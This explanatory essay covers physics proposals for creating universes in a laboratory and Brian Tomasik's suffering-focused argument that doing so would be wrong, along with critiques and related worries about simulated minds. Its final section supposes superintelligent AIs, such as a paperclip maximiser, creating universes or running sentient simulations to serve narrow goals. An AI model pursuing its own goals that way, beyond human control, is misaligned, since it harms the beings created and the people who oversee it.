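# Brian Tomasik on lab universes, simulated worlds and the suffering they could contain

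## How physicists came to ask whether a universe could be made in a laboratory

Brian Tomasik is an American essayist who writes about how to reduce suffering, mostly on his website Essays on Reducing Suffering, and who used the name Alan Dawrst in his early years online. His ethics are suffering-focused, meaning that he puts preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness. This drew him to the cosmological question of whether people, or whatever comes after them, could make new universes. In an essay on his website, he calls the probability small but non-negligible, and he thinks making them would be very wrong because of the suffering they would contain.

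A lab universe is a new universe that someone deliberately makes from a small amount of matter and that then separates from ours. Physicists also speak of baby or child universes, though they use those names for natural ones too. Tomasik takes his explanation from Gordon McCabe's *How to create a universe*, which describes making a little matter expand so violently that it becomes as large as the observable universe.

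### False vacuum and inflation

In modern particle theory, fields fill even empty space, and the value of a field determines how much energy each cubic centimetre holds. The state with the least energy is the true vacuum. A false vacuum is a temporary state with a high energy density, in which the field sits on a plateau or in a dip above the lowest point of its energy curve.

In *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling*, a review written about a decade after he proposed inflation, Alan Guth uses a piston to show that false vacuum has negative pressure. If someone pulls the piston out of a chamber filled with false vacuum, the density stays the same, whereas a gas would thin. The chamber therefore holds more energy, which the person must have supplied by pulling against the false vacuum. This means the pressure $p$ of the false vacuum is negative, and it equals $-\rho c^2$,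 where $\rho$ is the mass density. In general relativity, the gravity that slows cosmic expansion is proportional to $\rho + 3p/c^2$. For false vacuum this equals $-2\rho$, so gravity pushes things apart.

A region of false vacuum therefore grows exponentially, and this growth is called inflation. Guth's worked example uses the energy scale of grand unified theories, which merge three of the forces of nature at around $10^{14}$ GeV (one GeV is roughly the mass-energy of a proton). A patch about $10^{-24}$ centimetres across grows by a factor of at least $10^{25}$ in about $10^{-32}$ seconds, reaching at least 10 centimetres. Then the false vacuum decays, its energy turns into hot particles, and the universe evolves as the standard big bang theory describes.

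Different regions of false vacuum decay at different times. False vacuum has something like a half-life, and for inflation to work it must expand faster than it decays. If half of it decays while the rest grows eightfold, there is four times as much as at the start. The false vacuum therefore never runs out, and new universes keep forming from it. This is called eternal inflation, and it is why Tomasik worries about more than one extra universe. He quotes Andrei Linde, another founder of the theory, who wrote that a milligram of matter in such a state might produce "not one universe but infinitely many".

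### The recipe

Without inflation, Guth reckons, a universe like ours needs about $10^{65}$ grams of ingredients. With it, the only ingredient is some 10 kilograms of false vacuum. The missing energy is less of a scandal than it sounds, because the energy of gravity counts as negative and, in a closed universe, exactly cancels the energy of the matter. (Other physicists prefer to say that energy simply isn't conserved when space expands.)

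A small ball of false vacuum surrounded by ordinary space poses an apparent paradox, because an observer inside expects the ball to inflate, while an observer outside sees a region of negative pressure and expects the surroundings to squeeze it. Guth had worked out the answer in 1987 with Steven Blau and Eduardo Guendelman. The ball expands by making new space, without pushing outward into ours. If our space were a flat rubber sheet, the false vacuum would be a blister that swells out behind the sheet, joined to it by a narrow neck, while the rest of the sheet stays flat.

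The neck is a wormhole, and Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman (2018) note in *From Black Holes to Baby Universes* that keeping a wormhole open would take exotic matter with negative energy. Without it, the neck pinches shut and the blister becomes a closed universe with no link to its parent. Only a very small black hole remains on our side. It would give off Hawking radiation, the faint glow that theory predicts for black holes, and evaporate.

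### The singularity, and three ways around it

Guth compares the wall of a ball of false vacuum to a marble rolling towards a hill. If the ball has too little mass, it grows, stops and shrinks again. Above a critical mass, about 10 kilograms in his example, the wall clears the hill and the ball grows forever. But this second path begins at an initial singularity, where the ball has zero size and the curvature of space is infinite. Many physicists place a singularity of this kind at the big bang, but Guth remarks that none seem to be available today.

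Edward Farhi and Guth showed in *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory* (1987) that careful engineering could not remove the need for an initial singularity. Roger Penrose had proved that matter which collapses fast enough must end in a singularity. With time reversed, the same theorem implies that a region which expands fast enough must have begun in one. Their proof covers any spherical bubble in otherwise flat space, provided its matter obeys an energy condition that almost all classical theories satisfy. Farhi and Guth could not settle the non-spherical case, but they called the obstacle apparently insurmountable.

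In *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory* (1990), Edward Farhi, Alan Guth and Jemal Guven proposed using quantum mechanics to avoid the need for a singularity. They would start with a bubble light enough to make without one. Under classical physics, the bubble would grow a little and collapse. But a quantum object can sometimes tunnel through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, and the small bubble might tunnel into a large one of the same mass. Their calculation only partly succeeded. One method had flaws that they traced to how they had sliced spacetime. The other gave a solution that was not a proper spacetime, which they named a "pseudomanifold", and they conjectured that the answer it gave was right. Fischler, Morgan and Polchinski got the same answer by a different method, which is decent evidence for the formula.

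In the formula, the odds fall exponentially with a number of order $1/(G\chi^2)$, where $G$ is Newton's constant and $\chi$ is the rate of inflation. Guth treats the odds at the grand unified scale as zero for any laboratory, though they are less hopeless near the Planck scale, around $10^{19}$ GeV, where gravity is as strong as the other forces. The process is also conceptually puzzling. *Eternal Inflation, past and future* (2007) points out that the bubble has to tunnel through a black hole's horizon into a region it could not reach by any ordinary path. The formula also still works as the bubble's mass goes to zero, and in that limit the parent universe seems to play no part in creating the new one.

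In *Hard Art of the Universe Creation* (1991), Linde is more sceptical than the line Tomasik quotes suggests. The tunnelling papers had assumed a bubble with a very thin wall, and Linde knew of no standard version of the newer inflationary models where this holds. It was also unclear how to make the starting bubble. The known method is to heat a region until it drops into the false vacuum, but in realistic models the heat then carries far more energy than the vacuum does, and a bubble full of hot gas behaves quite differently from an empty one.

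He instead estimated how often random fluctuations of a field would accumulate to form a region large enough to inflate. In one simple model, heating the laboratory as far as is useful gives a probability of at most about $\exp(-C\pi^2/\lambda^{3/4})$, where $C$ is a number near 1 and $\lambda$ is the strength with which the field acts on itself. If $\lambda$ is near 1, the exponent is about −10, which gives a probability of roughly 1 in 20,000. If $\lambda$ is $10^{-12}$, roughly the value Guth says inflation needs to produce galaxies correctly, the exponent is about −10 billion. Linde replies that nature may have several such fields, and that the most strongly interacting one would determine the probability. Even so, he concludes that the laboratory would have to approach the Planck temperature.

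A third proposal starts with a particle instead of a bubble. In *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?*, Sakai, Nakao and colleagues (2006) argue that a small false-vacuum bubble collapses as soon as it is made, leaving it almost no time to tunnel. A magnetic monopole, a heavy particle with a single magnetic pole, has false vacuum at its core and can be stable. (*Creation and Structure of Baby Universes in Monopole Collisions*, from 1998, had already considered colliding several monopoles.) In Sakai and colleagues' simplified model, a monopole with a mass of 0.58 in their units oscillates, while one with a mass of 0.64 inflates. An experimenter could therefore make a monopole inflate by adding mass, for instance by letting a shell of field energy fall onto it. At an intermediate mass of 0.61, a stable monopole could tunnel into an inflating one, with reasonable probability if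 its energy density is not far below the Planck density.

There is still a singularity, as Farhi and Guth said, but in this model it lies in the experimenter's future, so nobody has to begin with one, which is a real advance on the bubble. However, the solution passes through the inner horizon of a charged black hole, which small disturbances may destroy, and Sakai and colleagues admit that the solution's physical meaning is unclear. Also, nobody has ever detected a monopole.

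### Ten kilograms or a milligram

Popular accounts give very different figures for the amount of matter needed. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, in *Can we make a new universe?* (2021), gives about 10 kilograms as the most optimistic case. Linde's figures go down to a hundred-thousandth of a gram. Both use much the same formula at different energies.

To inflate, a region must be wider than its own horizon, the distance $1/H$ beyond which expansion outruns light. In units where $c = \hbar = 1$, this distance is roughly $M_p/\sqrt{V}$, where $V$ is the energy density of the false vacuum and $M_p$ is the Planck mass, $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ GeV or 0.02 milligrams. Multiply the density by the volume and the energy needed is

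$$M \sim V \times \left(\frac{M_p}{\sqrt{V}}\right)^3 = \frac{M_p^3}{\sqrt{V}} = \frac{M_p^3}{\mu^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the energy scale of inflation, defined by $V = \mu^4$. Guth's critical mass is the mass of false vacuum in a sphere of radius $1/\chi$, and keeping the geometrical factors multiplies the rough estimate by about 0.17.

| Energy scale of inflation | Rough estimate | With Guth's factor |
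|---|---|---|
| $10^{14}$ GeV | 320 kg | 56 kg |
| $10^{15}$ GeV | 3 kg | 0.6 kg |
| $10^{18}$ GeV | 3 mg | 0.6 mg |
| $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ GeV (Planck) | 0.02 mg | 0.004 mg |

For grand unified theories, Linde gives a mass of about a hundred kilograms and Guth about ten. Both are order-of-magnitude figures, and the table's values fall between and around them, so the scaling is consistent with their estimates. The critical mass is not a strict minimum, because, as *Solitons as Key Parts to Produce a Universe in the Laboratory* notes, tunnelling allows an arbitrarily small starting mass, though with lower odds of success.

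The milligram version is not the easier experiment, though, because it needs a much denser false vacuum. False vacuum at $10^{14}$ GeV already has a density of about $10^{74}$ grams per cubic centimetre. Density rises with the fourth power of the energy scale, so at $10^{18}$ GeV it is $10^{16}$ times higher. Hossenfelder puts the mass-equivalent that the Large Hadron Collider works with at $10^{-20}$ grams, and even the Planck mass is about $10^{15}$ times that.

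### What the makers could do with it

According to Linde, people who made a universe could do very little with it. They could not draw energy from it, because that would violate energy conservation on our side. They could not enter it either, because it is microscopic and extremely dense at first and later disconnects from our universe. Even leaving a written message would fail, because inflation would stretch any mark on the young universe so far that its inhabitants would spend billions of years inside the corner of a single letter.

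Linde found one exception. If the underlying theory allows many different vacuum states, each with its own particle masses and forces, the makers might steer the new universe into one of them by choosing the right temperature, pressure and external fields. The message would then be the laws of physics in that universe. He offers this half as a joke (he wonders whether a "physicist hacker" made our universe) and gives no procedure. It is the only way anyone in this literature proposes to control conditions inside the new universe, and that control ends when the neck closes. The makers might not know they had succeeded, since Ansoldi and colleagues doubt that collider staff could tell a child universe from an ordinary microscopic black hole.

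### The physics in 2025 and 2026

Some experiments described as universes in a laboratory are analogues that create no new space. Light in certain metamaterials, which are artificially structured materials, obeys the same equations as light in a flat spacetime with two dimensions of space. Clouds of ultracold atoms can mimic an expanding cosmos, and the bibliography of *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026) includes an article called "FRW universe in the laboratory", where FRW refers to the standard equations for an expanding universe. Tomasik mentions the metamaterials and assumes that they lack the moral importance of lab universes because they are so small.

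Work on real child universes continues, but most of it concerns ones that form naturally. Milligan, Padilla and Mulryne (2026), in *Black holes from a Higgs-like field in the radiation era*, simulated patches of the early universe in which a field had jumped over an energy barrier. Each patch collapsed into a black hole. Where the surrounding barrier region was large and energetic enough, it then inflated, formed a wormhole throat and pinched off, though an outside observer would see only an ordinary black hole. *Cosmological Consequences of Domain Walls Biased by Quantum Gravity* (2025) finds another natural route. Its threshold radius is about 30% larger than the one for a simple black hole, which makes child universes exponentially rarer. *Can we live in a baby universe* (2025) considers whether our universe began this way. These results don't help an experimenter much, because they depend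 on an early universe that was already expanding after its own big bang, and a laboratory doesn't have those conditions.

In the most relevant recent work, *Starting inflation in asymptotically flat spacetimes*, Brady, Baumgarte and Clough (2026) simulated a single patch of inflating field with empty, flat space far away, which is close to the laboratory set-up. Patches with a radius below about 2.5 times the inflationary length (the $1/H$ of the mass estimate) collapsed into black holes. Larger patches inflated and formed a throat that would eventually pinch off, much as Guth had drawn it. But the patch had to be expanding from the start. If it starts out contracting, inflation always fails unless something violates the energy condition, and Brady and colleagues know of no basic principle that would supply the initial expansion. The obstacle that Farhi and Guth found nearly forty years ago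 therefore remains in classical physics.

A separate dispute, about what a closed universe could contain, comes from holography, the study of theories in which a quantum system on the boundary of a space encodes everything inside it. *A no-go theorem for large N closed universes* (2025) addresses several results which suggest that a closed universe has only one possible quantum state. Taken literally, this means that nothing inside could happen differently, and it is hard to see how anyone could live there. *Towards a holographic description of closed universes* (2025) rejects one of the main arguments for this, giving an example in which the formula behind it fails. *The Baby Universe is Fine and the CFT Knows It* (2025) goes further, arguing that ordinary physics applies inside and that there can be observers there, but that the boundary theory can't be used to find out what they see, much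 as nobody outside a sealed laboratory can read its instruments. If ordinary physics does apply inside, a child universe could have inhabitants, though the models in this dispute have a different geometry from our universe, so their results may not apply to it.

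## Tomasik's argument that creating a universe would be wrong

Tomasik's moral argument is about those possible inhabitants. He has been making it since at least 2008, and it has changed a good deal.

### The early version

In October 2008 the blog The Hoover Hog published an interview with "Alan Dawrst". The interviewer mentions that Dawrst had already thought a lot about laboratory universes, so he had probably written about them by then. The essay certainly existed by June 2011, when multifoliaterose, a user of the forum LessWrong, quoted its abstract under the title *Creating Infinite Suffering: Lab Universes*. Tomasik has since renamed it *Lab Universes: Creating Infinite Suffering*. It now quotes a book and an article from 2017, so he revised it in that year or later.

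The early version of the argument rests on small animals. In the interview, Tomasik said that if a random universe has any chance of producing sentient life, then infinitely many universes would almost surely contain infinite suffering. He granted that the same goes for happiness, but he expected suffering to dominate because life at the level of a fish or an invertebrate seems much more likely to evolve than intelligent life. The smallest and most numerous animals have far more offspring than can survive. Most of these offspring die before they mature, and the rest often have short lives. Tomasik said he would rather not exist than live for a few weeks as a fly and die of venom in a spider's web.

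The 2011 abstract makes the same case and starts from the same reasoning about infinity, but the current essay has very little about animals. It describes tortured people and repeated Holocausts, and lists moral principles that count against causing such suffering. Tomasik has moved from arguing that there would be more pain than happiness to arguing that the happiness wouldn't excuse the pain.

### From one experiment to every possible history

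The reasoning goes like this:

1. Someone starts inflation in a laboratory, and the inflation is eternal.
2. Eternal inflation produces infinitely many universes.
3. Random quantum processes set the starting conditions of each universe.
4. Every history with a probability above zero therefore occurs infinitely many times.
5. Histories that contain atrocities have a probability above zero, since ours is one of them.
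6. Whoever started the inflation has therefore caused infinitely many atrocities.

A history here means everything that happens in a universe over some period, such as its first 13.7 billion years. Tomasik follows the cosmologists Jaume Garriga and Alex Vilenkin in assuming that only finitely many histories of a given length are possible. If the range of histories were continuous, any exact history might have probability zero, and the Holocaust might then never recur in every detail. Tomasik notes that his argument doesn't need this assumption, only that a random universe has some chance of containing suffering.

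To get from random conditions to endless repetition, he cites the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard theorem of probability. Take a series of independent events with probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3, \dots$ If these probabilities add up to infinity, then with probability one infinitely many of the events happen. The proof is short. The chance that none of the events happens from the $n$th onward is

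$$\prod_{k \ge n} (1-p_k) \le \exp\left(-\sum_{k \ge n} p_k\right) = 0,$$

and this holds however large $n$ is, so there is always another one to come.

Suppose a particular terrible history has a probability of $10^{-100}$ in each universe. In $10^{102}$ universes, it should occur about 100 times, and the chance that it never occurs is $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. In infinitely many universes, the expected number of occurrences is infinite, and the chance that it never occurs is zero.

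Tomasik also addresses a warning from Vilenkin's book *Many Worlds in One* that an infinite collection of universes need not include every possible history. The series 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, for example, is infinite but never includes an even number. That series follows a rule that excludes even numbers, but no such rule exists if chance sets the starting conditions, as Vilenkin himself says it does in inflation. In that case, only histories with a probability of zero can be missing from the collection.

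The lemma requires independence, which makes the argument weaker than the essay suggests. Suppose a single coin toss at the start of the experiment decides whether all the universes can support life. Each universe then has a 50% chance of supporting life, and those chances add up to infinity, but there is still a 50% chance that none of them does.

Something similar could happen in a real experiment. Tomasik quotes Linde, who writes, while discussing whether a universe's makers could choose its physical constants, that inflation at a high enough energy density goes on forever and produces regions with every possible type of physical law. This variety doesn't appear if inflation starts at a low density, as Linde thinks it often would in a laboratory. All the universes from one experiment might then share the same laws, and if those laws rule out life, none of the universes would contain suffering.

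Tomasik doesn't discuss this problem. It doesn't defeat his argument, because the random starting conditions would still vary among universes with the same laws. But infinite suffering would no longer be certain, and its probability would equal the probability that the shared laws permit life. Linde also links eternal inflation to a high starting density, so an experiment that starts at a lower density might produce only one universe.

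### Infinite happiness

The same reasoning applies equally to happiness. An experiment that repeats every atrocity infinitely often also repeats every long, contented life infinitely often, and subtracting one infinity from the other gives no definite answer. If you count two happy lives for each miserable one, the running total rises forever, but if you count the same lives in the opposite ratio, it falls forever.

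In 2008 Tomasik answered by considering the balance of happiness and suffering in a typical universe, which depends heavily on insects. He put the number of insects on Earth at $10^{18}$ and the probability that they can suffer at about 0.2. Even if that probability were one in a million, he said, the expected number of suffering insects would be more than 100 times the number of humans. Insects could therefore dominate the total, but their lives may not be bad on balance. A fly might live well for weeks before a spider kills it, or feel too little for its death to matter much. Nobody has measured this, and the estimate would also have to hold for life on other planets.

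In *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, multifoliaterose (2011) also points out that, by the same arithmetic, someone who thinks the average universe is good should devote all their efforts to making more of them. multifoliaterose considers several ways to avoid this reasoning and finds none convincing. Refusing to reason about infinity doesn't help, because a large enough finite number of universes raises the same problem. We can't assume that the good and the bad cancel exactly, because our own universe gives us some evidence about which is greater. Even if identical copies of a creature count as only one, the new universes might differ from each other in a huge number of ways.

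Multifoliaterose is bothered that a tiny probability of an enormous outcome can take over all of a person's decisions, and asks in the post whether this is "explicit reasoning gone nuts". Tomasik was unusually willing to reason this way in 2008. He told The Hoover Hog that he had given up atheism for Christianity because of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal punishment outweighs any finite loss. The objection applies mainly to dropping everything else to prevent lab universes, and someone who rejects doing that can still think it would be wrong to make one.

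### The moral premises

Tomasik's argument requires a premise on which happiness doesn't simply outweigh suffering. He lists several principles, each in a sentence or two, but doesn't discuss most of the objections below.

Tomasik begins with "never again", the promise people make about the Holocaust, and asks whether your conscience would be okay with "carrying out the Holocaust infinitely many times". This should move anyone who thinks preventing such a crime is close to an absolute duty. But the phrase "carrying out" is doubtful, because the killers in the new universe would make their own decisions, and many people hold you less responsible for what others choose to do than for what you do yourself. That excuse is weaker than usual here because the universe's makers would know beforehand that the killings were certain.

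Next he raises the problem of evil, the question of why a good god would create a world with so much suffering, and applies it to the makers. He imagines a woman in a new universe whose torturers are burning her skin, and who asks between screams, "Why God? Why?" Under the premise, the makers must have an answer for her. Some believers would say that free and compassionate people can exist only in a world with a real risk of evil, and a maker could give the same reply. But a god could also comfort the woman or compensate her after death, and the makers of a lab universe can do neither once the neck has closed.

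An atheist can also resist the comparison because a physicist has fewer options than an all-powerful god. The usual complaint against such a god is that he could have made something better. A physicist can only choose between a universe like this one and none at all, so the complaint doesn't apply to the physicist unless someone shows that making none would be better.

Tomasik's third principle is that the ends don't justify the means: happiness and beauty can't justify creating infinitely many torture victims along with them. He aims this at people who believe in moral rules, though he doesn't much believe in them himself and told The Hoover Hog that he was "more concerned with getting things done". Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, will reject it. Even a believer in rules could object that the torture is a side effect rather than a means, since nobody in the new universe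 becomes happy because someone else is in agony. Most rules of this kind permit a side effect if the good is large enough, which brings back the question of whether the happiness and beauty are enough to justify the torture.

The Asymmetry is a stronger argument. Its strict form holds that creating a miserable life is wrong, while failing to create a happy one is not. No one then has a duty to make a universe for the sake of the happy people in it, but the miserable people are a reason not to. Tomasik words it more mildly, writing that creating a life that suffers is *more* wrong than failing to create a happy one. This doesn't settle whether creating a universe is wrong. If a miserable life counts ten times as much as a happy one, a universe with eleven happy lives for every miserable one is still good on balance, so Tomasik again needs his claim about animals.

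Utilitarians who add up all happiness and suffering reject both forms, because they think a happy life is worth creating for its own sake. The strict form also doesn't account for the view that nobody is obliged to create happy lives, but that any happy lives created help to make up for the miserable ones that come with them. Many people probably think about parenthood in roughly this way.

Tomasik gives the remaining principles only a line in the essay. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to people who are badly off, but the usual versions make that weight finite, so enough happiness can still outweigh the suffering. "Non-positive-focused utilitarianism" covers views that aim at reducing suffering instead of adding happiness. If such a view holds that happiness can't compensate for suffering, it implies that creating any universe with suffering in it is wrong. Magnus Vinding, a philosopher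 whom Tomasik thanks in the essay, defends a related view in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, which would put the interests of those in extreme suffering first. Views like these give Tomasik's argument the strongest support, but few people hold them.

Tomasik also mentions the wrongness of "playing god", an objection that would apply even to a universe of pure bliss. The referees of Linde's 1991 paper had a related worry, that his remark about a "physicist hacker" would offend religious readers. Linde changed the title and abstract but kept the remark. Don Page, a physicist and evangelical Christian, isn't troubled by the objection because he believes that God made the universe out of nothing, whereas people in a laboratory would need a particle and a very large machine to make one.

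### What the physicists said

Zeeya Merali is a journalist with a doctorate in cosmology who co-wrote the 2018 review with Ansoldi and Guendelman. For her book *A Big Bang in a Little Room* (2017), she asked the people involved about the moral question. Some physicists told her that such things were beyond their purview, and Merali remarked that only Page seemed to have thought about the ethics. In Backreaction's *Book review* (2017), Hossenfelder suggests that this is because only Page believes the idea has scientific merit. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the work of Guendelman and Sakai, who have both studied ways to create a universe.

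Merali reports their answers in *The idea of creating a new universe in the lab*, a June 2017 article that Big Think later republished. Guendelman felt no discomfort. He compared physicists who think about making a universe to parents who decide whether to have children, knowing that the children will feel pain as well as joy.

This reply has some force. Parents also create people who never agreed to it, and they know their child will suffer some pain. If that were enough to make creation wrong, nearly everyone's parents did wrong. Tomasik's essay quotes the comparison without answering it, but his premises suggest some differences. The makers of a universe would lose contact with it almost immediately, so they could not look after its inhabitants as parents look after a child. They would also mostly be creating small animals, if his picture of nature is right, whereas parents have fairly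 good evidence that their child will be glad to be alive.

If one child in a million has a life of unbearable suffering, any particular couple will almost certainly not have such a child, but someone who creates infinitely many lives will create some like that. This difference between risk and certainty has limited force, however. Humanity has roughly 130 million children a year, so at those odds about 130 of them would have such lives, and few people conclude that everyone should stop having children.

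An ethicist writing for the BMJ's blogs argues that uncertainty is a good reason not to have children, especially when would-be parents have reasonable doubts about the child's quality of life. For a reader who agrees, Guendelman's comparison counts against both having children and creating universes. Vinding calls the case against new universes "universe anti-natalism", after anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong.

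Sakai, whose monopole proposal is one of the more developed methods for making a universe, was more cautious. He agreed that making universes is a difficult issue that society should worry about in the future, but he had no ethical concerns about his own work now because an experiment is decades away.

Tomasik's premises don't contradict this, because they concern whether making a universe is wrong, and someone could accept all of them and still think there is no hurry. If anything, "decades" looks optimistic, since today's accelerators are far from reaching the energies required. There are other reasons not to wait. Nobody can call a universe back once it has separated, so the decision has to come before the first success, and by then people who have spent years building the equipment may not be the best judges. Sakai is also publishing calculations that others could use whether or not they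 share his worries. But these are reasons to settle the question before anyone builds the machine, which could leave a lot of time.

The fullest argument for creating universes comes from Anders Sandberg, then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to Merali's article, he thinks more intelligent life can be good in itself, whatever form it takes, so making universes might even be a duty. Merali told WBUR, a Boston radio station, that the most persuasive argument in favour came from an Oxford philosopher, whom she didn't name but who was evidently Sandberg. She added the claim that there are more good things than bad. Tomasik denied this in his early argument, and if happiness can't compensate for suffering, as some views hold, it wouldn't matter even if it were true.

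An excerpt from the book, *What are the ethics of creating new life in a simulated universe?*, quotes Sandberg directly on a different point. He says intelligent beings usually try to control their surroundings and improve them for their own benefit, so a universe full of intelligent observers should become slightly better to live in than one without any. Merali hadn't considered this before and found it reassuring.

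It probably shouldn't have reassured her that much. Sandberg compares a universe that has intelligent life with one that doesn't, but the person in the laboratory is choosing between a new universe and no new universe. Intelligent life could improve a terrible place and still leave it terrible. It also arrives late, if at all. On Earth, animals lived and died for more than 500 million years before humans existed. Sandberg's phrase is also "better for itself", and while humans have made things better for humans, they have also built factory farms, which Tomasik counts among the great sources of suffering today.

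If intelligent life usually went on to relieve the suffering of other animals across its whole universe, the opposing argument would be much stronger and Tomasik's early case weaker, because the long future might outweigh the bad beginning. People with the strictest suffering-focused views would still object to the beginning.

Sandberg told Merali that philosophers have reached no consensus on when creating a universe would be acceptable. The excerpt sets out the main options: refuse to make any universe in which a sentient being might suffer, go ahead if total happiness exceeds total unhappiness, or look at the average. Merali asks which is better: a universe where nearly everyone is mildly happy and a few people suffer horrific torture, or one where half the population is deliriously happy and the other half slightly miserable. Sandberg says someone will find a counterexample to any answer.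 He suggested that badly treated beings in a computer simulation could be moved afterwards into a pleasant one. When Merali said this sounded like sending people to heaven, he admitted that he had stolen the idea. The makers of a lab universe couldn't move its inhabitants in this way.

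## Who might create new worlds, and how Tomasik would discourage it

Tomasik expects people to feel tempted to make a lab universe, even though it would be useless to them. He also thinks some kinds of AI would have better reasons to make one than people do.

### Motives for making a universe

In his essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik collects remarks from people who like the idea of creating universes. Some are curious, such as the physicist Brian Greene, who told NPR that he "might have a little trouble resisting" the chance to start one. Others like the thought of being a creator. One reader of a *New Scientist* article wrote, "I wanna be a god though!", and a commenter elsewhere joked about selling universes to the sort of people who pay to have a star named after them. These remarks come from interviews and internet jokes, so they are weak evidence of what anyone would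 do if they could create a universe.

A more serious motive is wanting more of what you value. In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, Tomasik warns that people with maximising ideologies, such as classical utilitarianism, may want to create as many new universes as they can. He also suspects that the people who decide will underrate pain, because they will mostly have had good lives and none will have been tortured or eaten alive. Letting all of humanity decide might not remove this bias, since humans live far better than almost all other animals.

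Tomasik asked roughly 100 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, whether they would favour creating lab universes; 37 said yes and 62 said no. He rightly wants further surveys before relying on this. With 99 answers, the sampling error alone is about 10 percentage points either way, and Turk workers aren't a random sample of the public. He also doesn't report how he worded the question, which could matter a lot when few respondents had ever thought about lab universes.

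The majority against making universes also gives less protection than it seems to, because one willing group is enough to make one. If ten groups could each make a universe, and each independently had a 37% chance of going ahead, the chance that all ten would refuse would be about 1%.

An AI might have a stronger motive than any of these people. The standard example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips that exist. It chooses actions by predicting how they change reality, which would include any new universes. Creating universes therefore serves its goal if some of them contain paperclips, even though the AI will never see them. Tomasik thinks the same reasoning applies to most simple goals, so many superintelligent AIs would at least consider making universes.

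An AI with local goals might not create new universes. Tomasik imagines one with the values of the United States military that wants only to keep America dominant in this galaxy. It would probably be indifferent to other universes, unless it noticed that some of them would also contain an America. Then it might create universes so that more Americas would win, or refrain because some would lose. An AI that wants to minimise something would usually have a reason not to create universes. Tomasik calls all this speculation, and nobody knows which goals a future AI would have.

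### Simulated worlds

Lab universes may turn out to be impossible, but simulated worlds need only computers. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, last updated 2019), Tomasik expects a civilisation that spreads through space to have astronomical computing power. He worries that it would run simulations detailed enough for the beings in them to be sentient.

A superintelligence might run simulations for scientific research. To learn what kinds of aliens exist, it could simulate evolution on many kinds of planet. If it modelled individual animals closely, it would reproduce the early, painful deaths that trouble Tomasik in nature. Scientists might also explore minds that never evolved. Tomasik imagines decillions of these (a decillion is $10^{33}$), built as reinforcement learners, which are programs that adjust their behaviour in response to rewards and penalties. The penalties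 might make them suffer if they were self-aware enough.

Planning is another reason to simulate worlds. The computer game *Total War: Rome II* plans moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations of a game and favours the moves that tend to turn out well. An AI with a real enemy might plan real wars in a similar way, and Tomasik argues that it would need to simulate the battles in detail to predict them accurately. If a simulated soldier panicked exactly as a real one would, he might really be terrified.

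This is less convincing than the evolution example. Detail takes computing power, and a planner only needs to know the outcome. A general doesn't have to make anyone feel fear to predict that frightened troops will run away. The argument works only where no model that uses less computing power predicts well enough.

Suffering could also arise without anyone intending to simulate a creature. A suffering subroutine is a part of a larger computation that resembles animals' pain processes closely enough to count as suffering. A large AI might use huge numbers of reinforcement learners as components, and its owners wouldn't have to be cruel, or even notice, for any suffering this caused to occur. Tomasik expects that profit and power may take precedence over pity. But whether such a component suffers depends on how closely it must resemble an animal's pain processes, and people who agree on every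 technical detail could still disagree about that.

Human control of AI might not reduce suffering much. Tomasik thinks humans are probably kinder than the average civilisation, but they would also tend to simulate minds like their own, which are more likely to be sentient. They might run simulated nature for its beauty and keep simulated animals as pets. An uncontrolled AI such as a paperclip maximiser wouldn't have those reasons to run simulations, but it would still do experiments and might need sentient robots to run its factories. In his list of beliefs, Tomasik gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI.

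In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Bradford Saad (2023) roughly estimates a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, provided technological progress doesn't halt in the next century. If they do become feasible, Saad gives about a 25% chance that nobody will run them on a large scale. Together, these estimates imply about a 45% chance (60% × 75%) that someone will. Saad also thinks people could easily run such simulations without believing that the minds inside are conscious.

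### Why Tomasik expects more suffering

Tomasik estimates about a 70% chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevents. In his list of beliefs the figure is 72%, and he describes most of the numbers there as quick intuitive guesses.

The estimate counts only suffering, not happiness, so someone could put the probability at 99% and still want to colonise space for the sake of all the good lives. It also leaves out whatever people like Tomasik might gain by bargaining. For a claim about suffering alone, the probability may seem low, since a vastly larger population would normally contain more suffering in total.

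The other 30% covers ways colonists might prevent suffering elsewhere. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to help suffering animals on other planets. Colonists might also persuade aliens to run kinder simulations, or discover that some common physical process involves suffering and find a way to change it. Tomasik doubts that rescue missions would prevent enough suffering to outweigh what colonization might cause. Nobody has found any alien animals, environmentalists might object to interfering with them, and seeding a lifeless planet is easier than rescuing the inhabitants of a living one.

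More generally, he argues that a civilisation that captured most of its star's energy output could run far more minds than biology ever did, because life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of that output (Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's). Even if every planet within reach were full of suffering animals and the colonists rescued them all, total suffering would still rise unless the new computations contained very little suffering per unit of energy.

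Tomasik argues that most people who found a huge new source of computing power would use it to run more minds, because humans tend to promote life and consciousness, although a civilisation could use the energy for something that feels nothing. He notes that great power can create both more happiness and more suffering. In Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization*, he adds that even a fairly humane future could contain astronomically more of the worst experiences, such as being buried alive, because it would contain so many more minds. This argument is plausible if the future resembles the present, but weaker if designers can build minds that never feel agony.

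Some people answer that humanity should survive and decide later, when it knows more. Tomasik objects that this assumes the people in charge later will choose well. Effective Altruism's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* defends the opposite conclusion about human survival but largely grants him this point, because most of the expected harm probably comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't use the option to stop. It also raises a harder problem for Tomasik, which is that if humans don't colonise a region, aliens might, and they might treat its inhabitants worse.

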